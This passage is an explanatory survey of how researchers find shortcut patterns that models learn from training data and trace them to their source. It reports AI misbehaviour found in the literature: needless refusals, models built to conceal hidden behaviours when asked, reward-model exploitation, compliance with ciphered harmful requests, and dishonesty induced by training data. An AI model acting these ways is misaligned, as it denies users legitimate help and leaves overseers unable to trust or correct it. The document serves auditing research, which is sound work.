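# How researchers find the data patterns a model exploits and trace them to their source

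## What it means for a model to exploit a pattern in its data

Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5 said the sum was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) report the case in *Chunky Post-Training*, having found it with an automated search for misplaced behaviour. Because the model gave the right total, they attribute the error to some feature of the question that triggers a habit of contradicting the user, whether or not the user is wrong, rather than to bad arithmetic.

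A model exploits a pattern in its data when its output depends on an input feature that was correlated with certain answers in its training examples. Often its developers want this. It becomes a problem when nobody has noticed the pattern, because nobody can then predict where the model will apply it. Researchers usually investigate such cases by working backwards from an odd answer to the pattern, then to the training examples that contain it, and finally to whatever introduced it into those examples.

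### Where a language model's training data come from

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers a little at a time so that the model gives higher probability to the text in its training data, which are the examples it learns from. Nobody writes the rules that the finished model follows, so researchers have to work them out afterwards.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in documents of every kind. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a model of the same name with a pretraining mix of about 6 trillion tokens. Its developers, at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), publish their data. After pretraining, a model can continue text but is not yet much of an assistant. Post-training turns it into one, using example answers and rewards. Fine-tuning means further training an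 existing model on a smaller dataset, so the part of post-training that uses example answers is a kind of fine-tuning. Commercial developers follow the same order but disclose less about it. Anthropic describes a proprietary training mix for Claude Opus 5 of public internet text, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated, followed by post-training and fine-tuning.

Post-training data combine many separately made collections, each with its own authors, phrasing and format. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused most of the Olmo 3 post-training recipe, lists about 2.1 million example answers and 150 thousand pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. One set of chat conversations supplies 302,406 of the example answers, one set of mathematics problems supplies 149,958, and another chat collection supplies only 7,132. Murray and colleagues call these collections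 "chunks" and argue that a model learns the incidental differences between chunks along with the behaviour that each chunk's makers intended.

### Regularity, reliance, shortcut, source and origin

A regularity, or pattern, is a statistical relation in the training data: a word, format or topic tends to occur with a certain label or kind of answer. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, give a formal version for classifiers, models that assign each input one of a fixed set of labels. For a feature *a* and a label *y*, they require that

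P(Y = *y* | A = *a*) ≠ P(Y = *y*),

which means that the label is more common, or less common, among examples with the feature than among all examples. They call any such pair a spurious correlation. The inequality by itself is more neutral than that. Words of praise go with positive labels in film reviews, and there is nothing spurious about it, since praise is what a classifier of reviews should respond to.

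A model relies on a pattern if its output changes when someone changes the pattern in the input and holds everything else fixed. Reliance is a property of the trained model, so it can't be determined from the data alone. Ravuru and Srivastava studied ten patterns in MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or leaves it open. They trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the same pairs, then had another model rewrite sentences to remove a pattern while keeping the relation between the two sentences the same. BERT's predictions shifted in the expected direction for nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa's for only six. The one pattern neither model relied on was strong in the data. Having "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second multiplied the odds of the associated label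 by about ten. A rewrite can remove more than the pattern it targets, so the counts of nine and six may be slightly too high. The findings that a model did not rely on a pattern seem more reliable.

A shortcut is a pattern that gives right answers on the training data but fails where the intended rule would succeed. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) used the term in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* to group failures that researchers had until then discussed separately, such as image classifiers that recognised cows by the grass around them. In a toy demonstration, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners, and the network learned the positions. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but could only guess once the shapes moved. Shape, position and the number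 of white pixels all sorted the original pictures correctly, so no test on pictures of the same kind could have shown which rule the network had learned.

A pattern's source is the training examples, or the training signal, from which the model learned it. Its origin is the process that put the pattern into the source, such as an annotator's habit, a scanner, a reward or an earlier model. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that worked on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from elsewhere. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine that with how common pneumonia was there. The source here is the labelled X-rays, and the origin is the staff's practice of placing tokens on scans, together with the differences in pneumonia rates between hospitals.

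### Five questions, and an invented example

"The model learned it from the data" can be an answer to any of five questions:

- Which pattern predicts the output in the training data?
- Does the model rely on that pattern?
- Which training examples did the model learn it from?
- How did the pattern get into those examples?
- Why did training pick up this pattern and not another?

People often confuse these, and evidence about one can be poor evidence about the next. To see the difference, suppose a developer fine-tunes an assistant on 1,000 prompts with example answers, some of which contain computer code.

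| Wording of the prompt | Prompts | Answered with code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 200 | 170 | 85% |
| Not formal | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| All | 1,000 | 250 | 25% |

The pattern is strong. Code appears in 85% of the answers to formal prompts and in 10% of the answers to other prompts, and the odds ratio, (170/30) ÷ (80/720), is 51. But a model whose use of code doesn't depend on wording could produce the same table. The 250 prompts answered with code may be the 250 that ask for a program, and a model that wrote code for exactly those requests would produce the same figures.

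To measure reliance, the developer writes 100 requests that need no code, such as requests for a recipe or an explanation of a tax form, each in a formal and a plain version. Suppose the model replies with code to 30 of the formal versions and 2 of the plain ones. The difference, 28 percentage points, is the effect of formal wording on these requests. The 75-point difference in the training data is much larger, but it describes the dataset rather than how the model responds to a change in wording, so there was no reason to expect the two figures to match. The model also answered 70 of the 100 formal requests without code, so it has not adopted a rule that formal prompts get code.

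The developer still doesn't know where the model learned the association. Perhaps 150 of the 170 formal prompts with code come from a single collection of programming exercises. That collection may be the source, but the model could also have learned the association in pretraining, for example from technical manuals. Training again without the collection would help to decide. If the gap then shrinks, the developer has found a source, but still has to ask who made the exercises and how in order to learn how the pattern got into them. Their author might have had a language model rephrase the prompts for variety, and its versions might have tended to be ornate.

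If the 250 prompts are indeed the ones that ask for a program, the rule "write code when the user asks for a program" fits all 1,000 examples. The rule "write code when the prompt is formal" gets 110 of them wrong, because 30 formal prompts were answered without code and 80 other prompts were answered with it. Counting examples still can't explain why the model came to rely on wording at all, which depends on how training works.

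Murray and colleagues found a real case similar to this example. Tülu 3, an Ai2 assistant with published training data, produced code that nobody had asked for when prompts used formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in its training data, with 85% of those uses in one coding dataset.

Much less is known about Haiku's arithmetic. Murray and colleagues asked the model about the sum 2+5=7 in dozens of wordings, 20 times each. It always rejected the sum when asked "Is 2+5=7?" or "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", and never when asked "2+5=7?" or "Is it true that 2+5=7?". This is good evidence that Haiku relies on something in the prompt, but they have not identified what. They could see no rule of syntax or formatting that separates the two groups of wordings, and they traced behaviour back to training examples only in Tülu 3.

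### Why several rules fit the same examples

Most data for assistants consist of demonstrations. Each one shows that a behaviour should occur in some situation, but Murray and colleagues point out that the data rarely mark the full boundary of when it should. This problem differs somewhat from those in older work on shortcuts, where the right answer to each input was usually clear. For example, someone who builds a dataset to teach refusals will mostly write requests that deserve refusal. There are endless harmless requests that resemble them, and nobody may be assigned to write them. In the invented example, only the 30 formal prompts without code show the model where formal wording should not lead to code.

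Tülu 3's training data include 220 prompts that teach the model who made it. The trained model sometimes states that Ai2 also made other companies' models, including Claude. Those 220 prompts are consistent with both "Ai2 made me" and the broader "Ai2 makes AI models". The underlying model's pretraining text ran to December 2023, nine months after Anthropic announced Claude, so the model had some opportunity to learn who made Claude.

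In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with equally good scores on held-out data, meaning examples of the same kind set aside for testing. They trained systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records several times each, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. The resulting models performed equally well on the ordinary test but differently on tests that probed specific behaviours.

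D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification, in which the intended rule scores as well as its rivals and the data do not favor it, from cases in which the intended rule scores worse. Their example of the second is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they judged cancerous, possibly using information missing from the photograph, so a model that ignored the ink would have scored worse on such data. More photographs from the same clinics would only have confirmed the pattern.

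In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 8B on 200 examples that fit two simple rules equally well. Each example has two numbers and an answer exactly between them, such as 8 and 12 with the answer 10. "Add 2 to the first number" and "subtract 2 from the second" both give the right answer every time. They then tested the model on pairs where the rules disagree, such as 17 and 5, for which the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3. The model followed the first-number rule in 65.3% of cases and the second-number rule in 34.7%. This difference could reflect a preference for Chinese numerals rather than for whichever number comes first, because the first number was written in Chinese numerals and the second in English words.

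The same thing can happen with values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on different documents, then fine-tuned both on identical chats that express preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other's by a liking for American things. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The experiment shows that the chats are compatible with either value, and with no wider value at all. It doesn't show which one a model would infer from the chats alone, because the documents supplied the values.

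Unexpected generalisation is behaviour on new inputs that the people who chose the training data did not foresee. Reading the data beforehand seems to be a weak protection against it. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) showed machine-learning researchers examples from 64 datasets and had them predict a behaviour that training on each would induce. The researchers were right 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time on the same datasets. Ye and colleagues had searched for data whose effects readers would miss, so people may well do better on an ordinary dataset. But the problem also occurs outside the laboratory. They cite a dataset of business skills used to train Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic found after release had made the model more dishonest. They also cite emergent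 misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, leads to harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects.

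## Describing the odd behaviour and finding candidate patterns

People are poor at predicting these effects from the training data, so an investigation usually starts when someone notices an odd answer. Because language models normally pick each token partly at random, the same prompt can give different answers. A single odd answer may be one the model gives once in a thousand tries, or one that any model would give. Investigators therefore need to know how often the behaviour occurs, which prompts produce it, and how often other models do the same.

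### From an anecdote to a rate

To measure a behaviour, researchers first write a rubric, a rule for deciding whether a response counts as an example of it. Murray and colleagues wrote one for wrongful rebuttals, in which an assistant tells a user who is right that they are wrong. Telling a user that John F. Kennedy died of natural causes is a severe violation. Answering "Is the Earth round?" with "No, it is not round, it is an oblate spheroid" is a moderate one. Correcting a false claim is not a violation. Nonsensical prompts get low scores whatever the reply, because a model that disputes an invented term has done nothing wrong.

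Without such a rule, researchers can easily count the wrong thing. The previous section's figures for Claude Haiku 4.5's arithmetic are the rates at which it answered "No". One of the wordings was "Is 2+5≠7?", to which Haiku correctly answered "No" every time.

Applying the rubric to repeated samples gives a base rate for the behaviour. Tülu 3 sometimes answers a simple factual question with fiction, and it did so about 8% of the time on the prompts that Murray and colleagues checked. Somebody who tried such a prompt once would probably see nothing odd, and somebody who tried 20 times would still have about a 19% chance of never seeing the behaviour (0.92²⁰). Similarly, zero occurrences in 20 samples, as with Haiku on "2+5=7?", is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

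Rewording the prompt helps show how far the behaviour extends. Murray and colleagues varied both the phrasing and the numbers in Haiku's sums. Haiku rejected most small true sums, but accepted most that added a number to itself and some in which one number was twice the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same fault, but less consistently. The description "Haiku rejects most small true sums when asked 'Is *a*+*b*=*c*?'" is a much better starting point than the original anecdote.

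Running the same prompts on a second model helps show whether an odd behaviour is peculiar to the first model or a reasonable response to the prompt. Murray and colleagues formatted 1,500 logic questions like the data-extraction exercises in Tülu 3's training data. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, a model from another developer, changed only slightly. If both models had become terse, short answers might have been a reasonable response to the format.

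Failures can also depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company adds in its own app. Murray and colleagues mostly tested commercial models without one. When they added the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for Claude, failures became much rarer and harder to reproduce. Rates measured without a system prompt may therefore overstate how often users of the app see these failures.

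### Clustering an image classifier's heatmaps

After measuring a behaviour, the investigator needs candidates for the pattern behind it. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) presents an early, partly automatic method for finding them in image classifiers. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

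They studied two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small local features of a picture and applies a linear rule to the summary. The two did almost equally well on horses, with average precision of 81.60% and 80.45%, so the test scores gave no hint that they worked differently. The method has five steps:

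1. Compute a heatmap for each picture, showing how much each region contributed to the classifier's score for "horse". The technique, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the score and passes it back through the model. Unit *i* receives R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i z_ij) R_j, where z_ij is its contribution to unit *j* in the next layer. The shares that reach the pixels add up to the original score.
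2. Shrink the heatmaps to one common size and shape.
3. Link each heatmap to those most similar to it, and apply spectral clustering, which divides the resulting network into groups with many links inside them and few between them.
4. Compute the network's eigenvalues, numbers that summarise how it is connected. A large jump from one to the next suggests well-separated groups.
5. Have a person look at the pictures in each group and work out what they share.

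The Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures fell into four groups. In one, the heatmaps highlighted a horse and rider, and in another, hurdles and other riding scenery. In the other two, one of upright pictures and one of wide ones, they highlighted a source tag, a small copyright notice near the bottom of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing. Editing the tag out made the classifier miss the horse, and pasting it onto a picture of a sports car made the classifier label that picture "horse".

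The tag was already visible in individual heatmaps, so clustering was not needed to find it. Better evidence for the method is that it exposed a pattern in the neural network that Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. The network accepts only square pictures, so they had padded the others by repeating the pixels at their borders. Clustering turned up a group of aeroplane pictures that the network recognised partly by this padding, which for aeroplanes is mostly plain blue.

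The method needs access to the model's internals and a person to interpret the groups. A heatmap also shows where the relevant pixels are but not why they matter, so relevance on an aeroplane's body could come from its shape, colour or texture. Because the clustering compares heatmaps position by position, it works best on patterns that stay in one place, which is probably why a single kind of tag produced two groups. A tag that could appear anywhere in the image might not have formed a group at all.

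### Hiding part of the input

For some tasks, researchers can use a simpler check to find patterns in the dataset before examining a particular model. In natural language inference, the task behind the MNLI dataset described earlier, the first sentence of each pair is called the premise and the second the hypothesis. The hypothesis alone should reveal little about the answer. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier, which counts single words and pairs of adjacent words, on the hypotheses alone.

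On SNLI, a dataset built from photo captions, it gave the right label 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI (also called MNLI), it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for that baseline.

The clues came from the way people had written the sentences. Crowd workers received a premise and had to write one sentence that was definitely true given the premise, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. To see which words gave the label away, Gururangan and colleagues computed

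PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ],

which is positive when a word and a label occur together more often than they would by chance. They added 100 to each raw count so that very rare words would not dominate the list.

The results suggest that the workers took shortcuts when writing the sentences. For true sentences, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". For sentences that might be true, they added a reason or an adjective. For false ones, they used "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", or said that somebody was asleep, which contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" was also more common in false sentences, probably because so many of the original photographs showed dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some of this. In their example, the true sentence for two dogs running through a field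 was "There are animals outdoors", and the sentence that might be true included a purpose clause, "to catch a stick". Length also helped predict the label, as half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more tokens were of the "might be true" kind. Even the most predictive words were not very frequent, so the classifier's 67% accuracy must come from many small clues.

The problem extended beyond two datasets. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets and recommended that future dataset reports include it. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a model given only hypotheses still relied on "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" to predict contradiction in SNLI.

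These clues are in the data, but a model that reads both sentences might ignore them. So Gururangan and colleagues divided the test sentences into those their hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong, then tested three leading models on each group. On SNLI, the best model scored 93.4% on the sentences the classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the clues. The gap supports this, but sentences without obvious clues may also be harder for other reasons, so a direct test would be stronger evidence.

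Partial-input tests also miss any pattern that depends on how the parts relate. In SNLI, 8.8% of the hypotheses that follow from their premise consist entirely of words from that premise, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses. A classifier that never sees the premise cannot detect this overlap. The tests require an input with separable parts and a fixed set of labels, which conversations with an assistant rarely have.

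### Describing a dataset in words

In free text, somebody has to decide which features to count. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, had a language model propose them. Each feature is a plain description, such as "discusses the U.S. Election", which a language model marks as true (1) or false (0) of each text. The features then go into an ordinary statistical model, in which the probability of text *x* is proportional to

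exp(w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + …),

where φ₁(x) is 1 if the first description fits the text and w₁ is its weight. A positive weight makes texts that fit the description more common.

Nobody can try every possible English description, so Zhong and colleagues first represent each text as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and fit a numerical direction that separates the texts well. They sort the texts along this direction, show the sorted list to a language model and ask what the texts later in the list have in common. They keep the suggestions that match the direction best, then repeatedly replace the least useful description.

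The recovered descriptions reached an average F1 score of 0.64 on five collections with known topics, compared with 0.27 for simply asking a language model for descriptions. A score of 1 means that the descriptions pick out exactly the right texts. When applied to prompts where people had compared answers from two 2024 models, the method showed that Llama 3 70B did better against Claude 3 Opus on open-ended questions and worse on technical ones. The method is slow because a language model has to check every text against every candidate, and some of the descriptions overlap. It also can't find a pattern that the language model fails to put into words.

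Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, instead drew up the list of features in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts a language model's internal activity into a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number tends to respond to one recognisable concept. Jiang and colleagues ran texts through Llama 3.3 70B and converted its activity with an autoencoder that has 65,536 such numbers, 61,521 of which already had labels. A text counts as containing a concept if any of its tokens activates the corresponding number. Researchers can then compare two datasets by subtracting each concept's frequency in one from its frequency in the other.

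The same labels can reveal unexpected correlations within one dataset. Jiang and colleagues look for pairs of concepts that occur together far more often than chance predicts but whose labels have unrelated meanings, which excludes obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet". To test this, they hid ten artificial texts, including Croatian ones full of emojis, among 990 ordinary documents. The autoencoder method recovered the planted correlations. A language model that read the documents and listed correlations found them only sometimes, and its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the documents. For comparing the outputs of different models, using only language models also cost two to eight times as much as the autoencoder method.

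Jiang and colleagues then searched 10,000 of Tülu 3's training examples. Answers were more likely to contain the word "hope" when the prompt had mathematics, lists or mathematical typesetting code. The word came from solutions containing the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tülu 3 had learned this phrase, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's own assistant from the same model family, never used it. Tülu 3 also used it in answers to some programming questions, especially those with several parts and a named character.

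Murray and colleagues started from Tülu 3's answers and found the same habit. They found the correlation in over 100,000 of its training examples. When a prompt had parts numbered "1." and "2.", the answer contained the phrase 93% of the time. The pattern is unlikely to be a product of either method, because two searches with different starting points found it.

The autoencoder can only find concepts it learned from its training text, and some of its labels are wrong. There are also about 1.9 billion possible pairs for 61,521 labels, so a person still has to sort through the top of the list.

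### Searching with generated prompts

Dataset methods are of little use to outsiders when a developer keeps its training data private. SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures), which Murray and colleagues published in February 2026, requires only that its user can send prompts to a model and read the replies. The user supplies a rubric describing the behaviour to look for.

SURF searches over attributes of prompts, such as "The query is in Russian" or "The query is about cars". Murray and colleagues extracted their list of attributes from Tülu 3's training prompts. In each round, a language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five attributes. The target model answers them, and another model scores each answer from 0 to 100. A score above 70 is supposed to mean a failure that any user would find unwarranted. One answer scored 91 for dismissing a plain question about China's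 veterans' law as a "fabricated jailbreak attempt".

The highest-scoring prompts go into a store called the replay buffer, together with their scores and attributes. The first round draws attributes evenly. After that, the chance of drawing attribute *a* is proportional to its weight

w(a) = Σ_j s_j · 1[a ∈ A_j],

where s_j is the score of the *j*th prompt in the buffer, A_j is that prompt's set of attributes, and the bracketed term is 1 if *a* belongs to the set and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the buffer holds prompts that scored 90, 80 and 40. An attribute shared by the prompts with 90 and 80 has a weight of 170. One that occurs only in the prompt with 40 has a weight of 40, so the search draws it about a quarter as often. An attribute that appears nowhere in the buffer has a weight of zero and drops out. A single search can therefore settle early on one kind of failure, and Murray and colleagues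 typically run 15 in parallel, for about 20 rounds each.

The tests covered six commercial models released between September and November 2025, and Tülu 3, from November 2024. The results may not hold for later versions. The table shows, for each model and behaviour, the percentage of 75 search outputs that violated the rubric.

| Behaviour | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
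|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless refusal | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 13 | 100 | 97 |
| Analysis that ignores the user's needs | 12 | 91 | 39 | 63 | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Wrongful rebuttal | 52 | 39 | 9 | 23 | 12 | 13 | 85 |
| Needless code | 28 | 15 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 47 |
| Needless mathematics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 13 |

Haiku's 100 for refusals means that every output the search returned was a needless refusal. The figures are not base rates, so they don't show how often a model fails on ordinary requests. A zero is weak evidence that a failure is absent. GPT-5.1 has a zero for needless code, yet Murray and colleagues show it writing a Python program in response to a short list of plans for different weather. They suggest that the figures for mathematics may be low because models handle it better or because SURF is worse at finding such failures. Opus 4.5 did well on refusals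 and rebuttals, but it also helped to score the answers, which may have improved its results.

A search that keeps the worst answers will keep some that arose by chance. To check for this, Murray and colleagues took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, had each one reworded 20 times without changing its substance, and sampled 100 answers to every version, for a total of 90,000 answers per search. The average failure rate was generally in the tens of per cent, except for mathematics, and rewording lowered it only slightly. This is good evidence that most of the failures recur and do not depend on exact wording. It doesn't show how often users would run into them, because the search had selected the prompts.

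SURF can only look for failures that someone has written a rubric for, and its attributes came from a single dataset. Murray and colleagues tested only single exchanges, so they could not find failures that develop over a conversation. The attributes with the most weight are only candidates for what triggers the behaviour, and the same group's companion tool, TURF, tries to match them to training data.

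### Asking the model about itself

The easiest way to find a candidate pattern is to ask the model whether it does anything unusual. Ordinary models answer unreliably, and some have been trained not to disclose their behaviour. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to test investigation methods. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and doesn't disclose it when asked directly. Their automated investigator did best with tools that used other models to write varied prompts for the target model.

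Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to get models to describe their own behaviour accurately when asked directly. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, and then trained one adapter, a small set of additional weights, that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. They could then attach the adapter to copies with behaviours that were not in its training data. On AuditBench, an investigator using the adapter identified the hidden behaviour 59% of the time, against 53% with the next-best tool. The investigator had ten guesses per model, so both figures are higher than they would be with a single guess.

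The reports were better at naming behaviours than at explaining them. One test model had learned to exploit dozens of errors in a reward model, which scores answers during training. With the adapter, its reports included 16 of 52 such behaviours, up from 2 without it, but never the aim of getting high scores. Nine other models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in cipher. With the adapter, the reports from seven of them revealed the compliance at least once, but none mentioned the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues attribute this omission to the cipher's name having appeared only in the users' messages, which the models were not trained to produce. The omission is a serious gap for anyone looking for the input pattern that triggers a behaviour.

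Invented behaviours are the other main problem. Shenoy and colleagues report that their adapter often attributes behaviours from its own training set to models that don't have them. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, measured this on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, one of which had no hidden behaviour. Introspection adapters made up a behaviour in 59% of all responses. They always detected a model that inserted French phrases into English answers, but never detected one that switched to French altogether. On the model with no hidden behaviour, most of their wrong answers were invented quirks.

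Kutsyk and Zieliński's alternative trains a separate adapter for each model under investigation, using that model's own fine-tuning data. It invented behaviours in 29% of responses, and its average hit rate was 0.66, against 0.39 for introspection adapters. A hit means that at least one of five answers to a question was right. If the answers were independent, a model that was right only 20% of the time would have a hit rate of 0.67. Because the method needs the fine-tuning data, it is mainly useful to the model's developer. Still, it sometimes revealed behaviour that was not obvious from the data. For example, the response "I tend to say things that are not true" came from a model that had been trained only to answer trivia questions falsely but had gone on to give false answers more widely.

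### How searches mislead

All of these methods consider many candidates and report the most striking, so some of the patterns they report will be due to chance. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives the example of an investigator who runs 60 tests at the usual 5% significance level. About three will come out positive even if no real effect exists.

The usual remedy in exploratory work is the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false finds among everything reported. The investigator ranks the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank *k* at which the p-value is no more than (*k*/*m*) × *q*, where *q* is the false discovery rate they will tolerate, and accepts all results up to that rank. With 60 tests and *q* at 5%, a result that passes alone must have a p-value of about 0.0008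 or less, but if ten pass together, the largest of their p-values can be as high as 0.0083.

This correction requires the investigator to have all the results before deciding which to accept, but an automated search often proposes new candidates based on what it has already confirmed. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) therefore uses SAFFRON, a procedure that starts with an allowance for errors, uses some of it on each new test and adjusts the threshold as results come in. The tests use judgments held back for the purpose. Confirming small effects this way takes many judgments, because the smallest detectable difference is inversely proportional to the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many.

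Such corrections don't help if the judge's scores measure the wrong thing. SURF's judge is instructed to prefer surprising responses, which is sensible for finding failures but fills the list with vivid ones. In one example, Opus 4.5 treated a parent's message about accidentally locking their son in a room as a riddle whose answer was a donkey. Tülu 3's tendency to give very short answers in Malay is less striking and could easily rank lower, though it may affect more people. To estimate how common or serious a failure is, an investigator should score responses to a fresh sample of ordinary prompts, using a rubric that ignores how striking the responses are.

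People should also check some of the judge's verdicts. Kutsyk and Zieliński had an automatic judge pick out the self-reports that described a general tendency rather than just repeating the training examples. Independent raters who reviewed a sample of these agreed with the judge on only about 30%.

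## Testing whether the model relies on a candidate pattern

A pattern that turns up in a search may accompany the odd behaviour without causing it. To test whether the model relies on the pattern, an investigator changes only that pattern in a set of prompts and compares the model's answers. Ideally, the investigator repeats the test on a second model that never saw the suspected training data.

### Measuring the effect

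The usual measure of reliance is an average difference. For *n* prompts, let y_i(1) be the result for prompt *i* with the pattern and y_i(0) the result without it. The result can be a length, a score, or simply 1 if the answer contains code and 0 if it doesn't. The effect is

D = (1/*n*) Σ_i [y_i(1) − y_i(0)].

If *s* is the standard deviation of the *n* differences, an approximate 95% interval for the effect is D ± 1.96·*s*/√*n*. The invented assistant from earlier wrote code for 30 of 100 formally worded requests, and for 2 of the same requests in plain wording. If 29 requests got code only in the formal version, one only in the plain version and one in both, then *s* is 0.47, and the 95% interval for the effect of 28 percentage points is about 19 to 37 points. A bootstrap gives a similar interval without the formula. The investigator draws 100 requests at random from the original 100,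 allowing repeats, and recalculates the effect. After doing this thousands of times, they take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

Answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so extra answers add less information than extra prompts. Murray and colleagues checked their search results with 90,000 answers per search, which came from rewordings of only 45 prompts. A confidence interval calculated as if those answers were independent would be much too narrow.

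Murray and colleagues measure several of Tülu 3's habits as average differences. They study its very short answers in Malay by translating simple English questions and comparing how often the answers are short in each language. When asked in English how many planets there are, the model names all eight and explains what happened to Pluto, but in Malay it gives only the number.

Having one figure per habit also lets researchers compare versions of a model. Tülu 3 learned first from example answers, then from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and finally from rewards for answers that a program could check. The later stages strengthened some habits and weakened others in ways that Murray and colleagues could not predict, but generally did not remove them. The three habits that the researchers compared across model sizes appeared in the versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, most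 consistently in the smallest.

### Adding LaTeX to mathematics questions

NuminaMath, a mathematics collection, makes up 6.8% of the example answers in Tülu 3's training data. LaTeX, a typesetting code for mathematics, appears in 23% of its prompts, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics sets. An unusually high share of its answers, 65%, use sympy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. If the model learned to associate LaTeX with sympy, adding LaTeX to a question should make the model use sympy more often.

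Murray and colleagues tested this on questions from another dataset, MetaMathQA. They put a LaTeX tag in front of each question and dollar signs, which mark mathematics in LaTeX, around the numbers. These edits did not change the meaning of the questions, but Tülu 3's use of sympy rose by 50% and its accuracy fell.

Murray and colleagues attribute the fall to Tülu 3 being unable to run code. When it writes a sympy program, it has to make up the output, which is often wrong. They were surprised that the habit survived reinforcement learning on mathematics, which rewards correct answers.

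The rise in sympy use is good evidence of reliance, because the edit changed the model's method without changing the problem. The cause of the lower accuracy is less certain, since the added code might also make the questions harder to read. If made-up outputs are the cause, accuracy should fall mainly on questions where the edit led the model to use sympy. Murray and colleagues report no comparison model for this experiment. LaTeX may well appear alongside symbolic computing in pretraining data too, so other models might show a similar effect.

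### What a comparison model rules out

The test with restyled logic questions, described earlier, did have a comparison model, Qwen2-7B. The questions came from BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, and were rewritten in the style of data-extraction exercises, which use phrases such as "You will be shown" and "Context:" and ask for answers like "YES" or "No." The restyled questions did not specify an answer format, yet Tülu 3 often gave a single word where it would otherwise have shown its working, while Qwen2-7B barely changed.

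Qwen2-7B's stability counts against the ideas that the new style made the questions harder or that any model would take it as a request for a short answer. It doesn't show which part of Tülu 3's training caused the drop in accuracy, because the two models differ in both pretraining and post-training. Murray and colleagues attribute the drop to Tülu 3's data, which is plausible because they copied the style from those data, but the comparison can't establish it.

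A closer comparison would be Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which shares Tülu 3's pretraining but not its post-training. The closest would be Tülu 3 retrained without the extraction exercises. It would also help to restyle the questions in an equally elaborate format that does not occur in Tülu 3's data. If Tülu 3 also became terse in that format, the trigger would be unfamiliar formatting in general rather than this style.

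### Ruling out explanations for race recognition in X-rays

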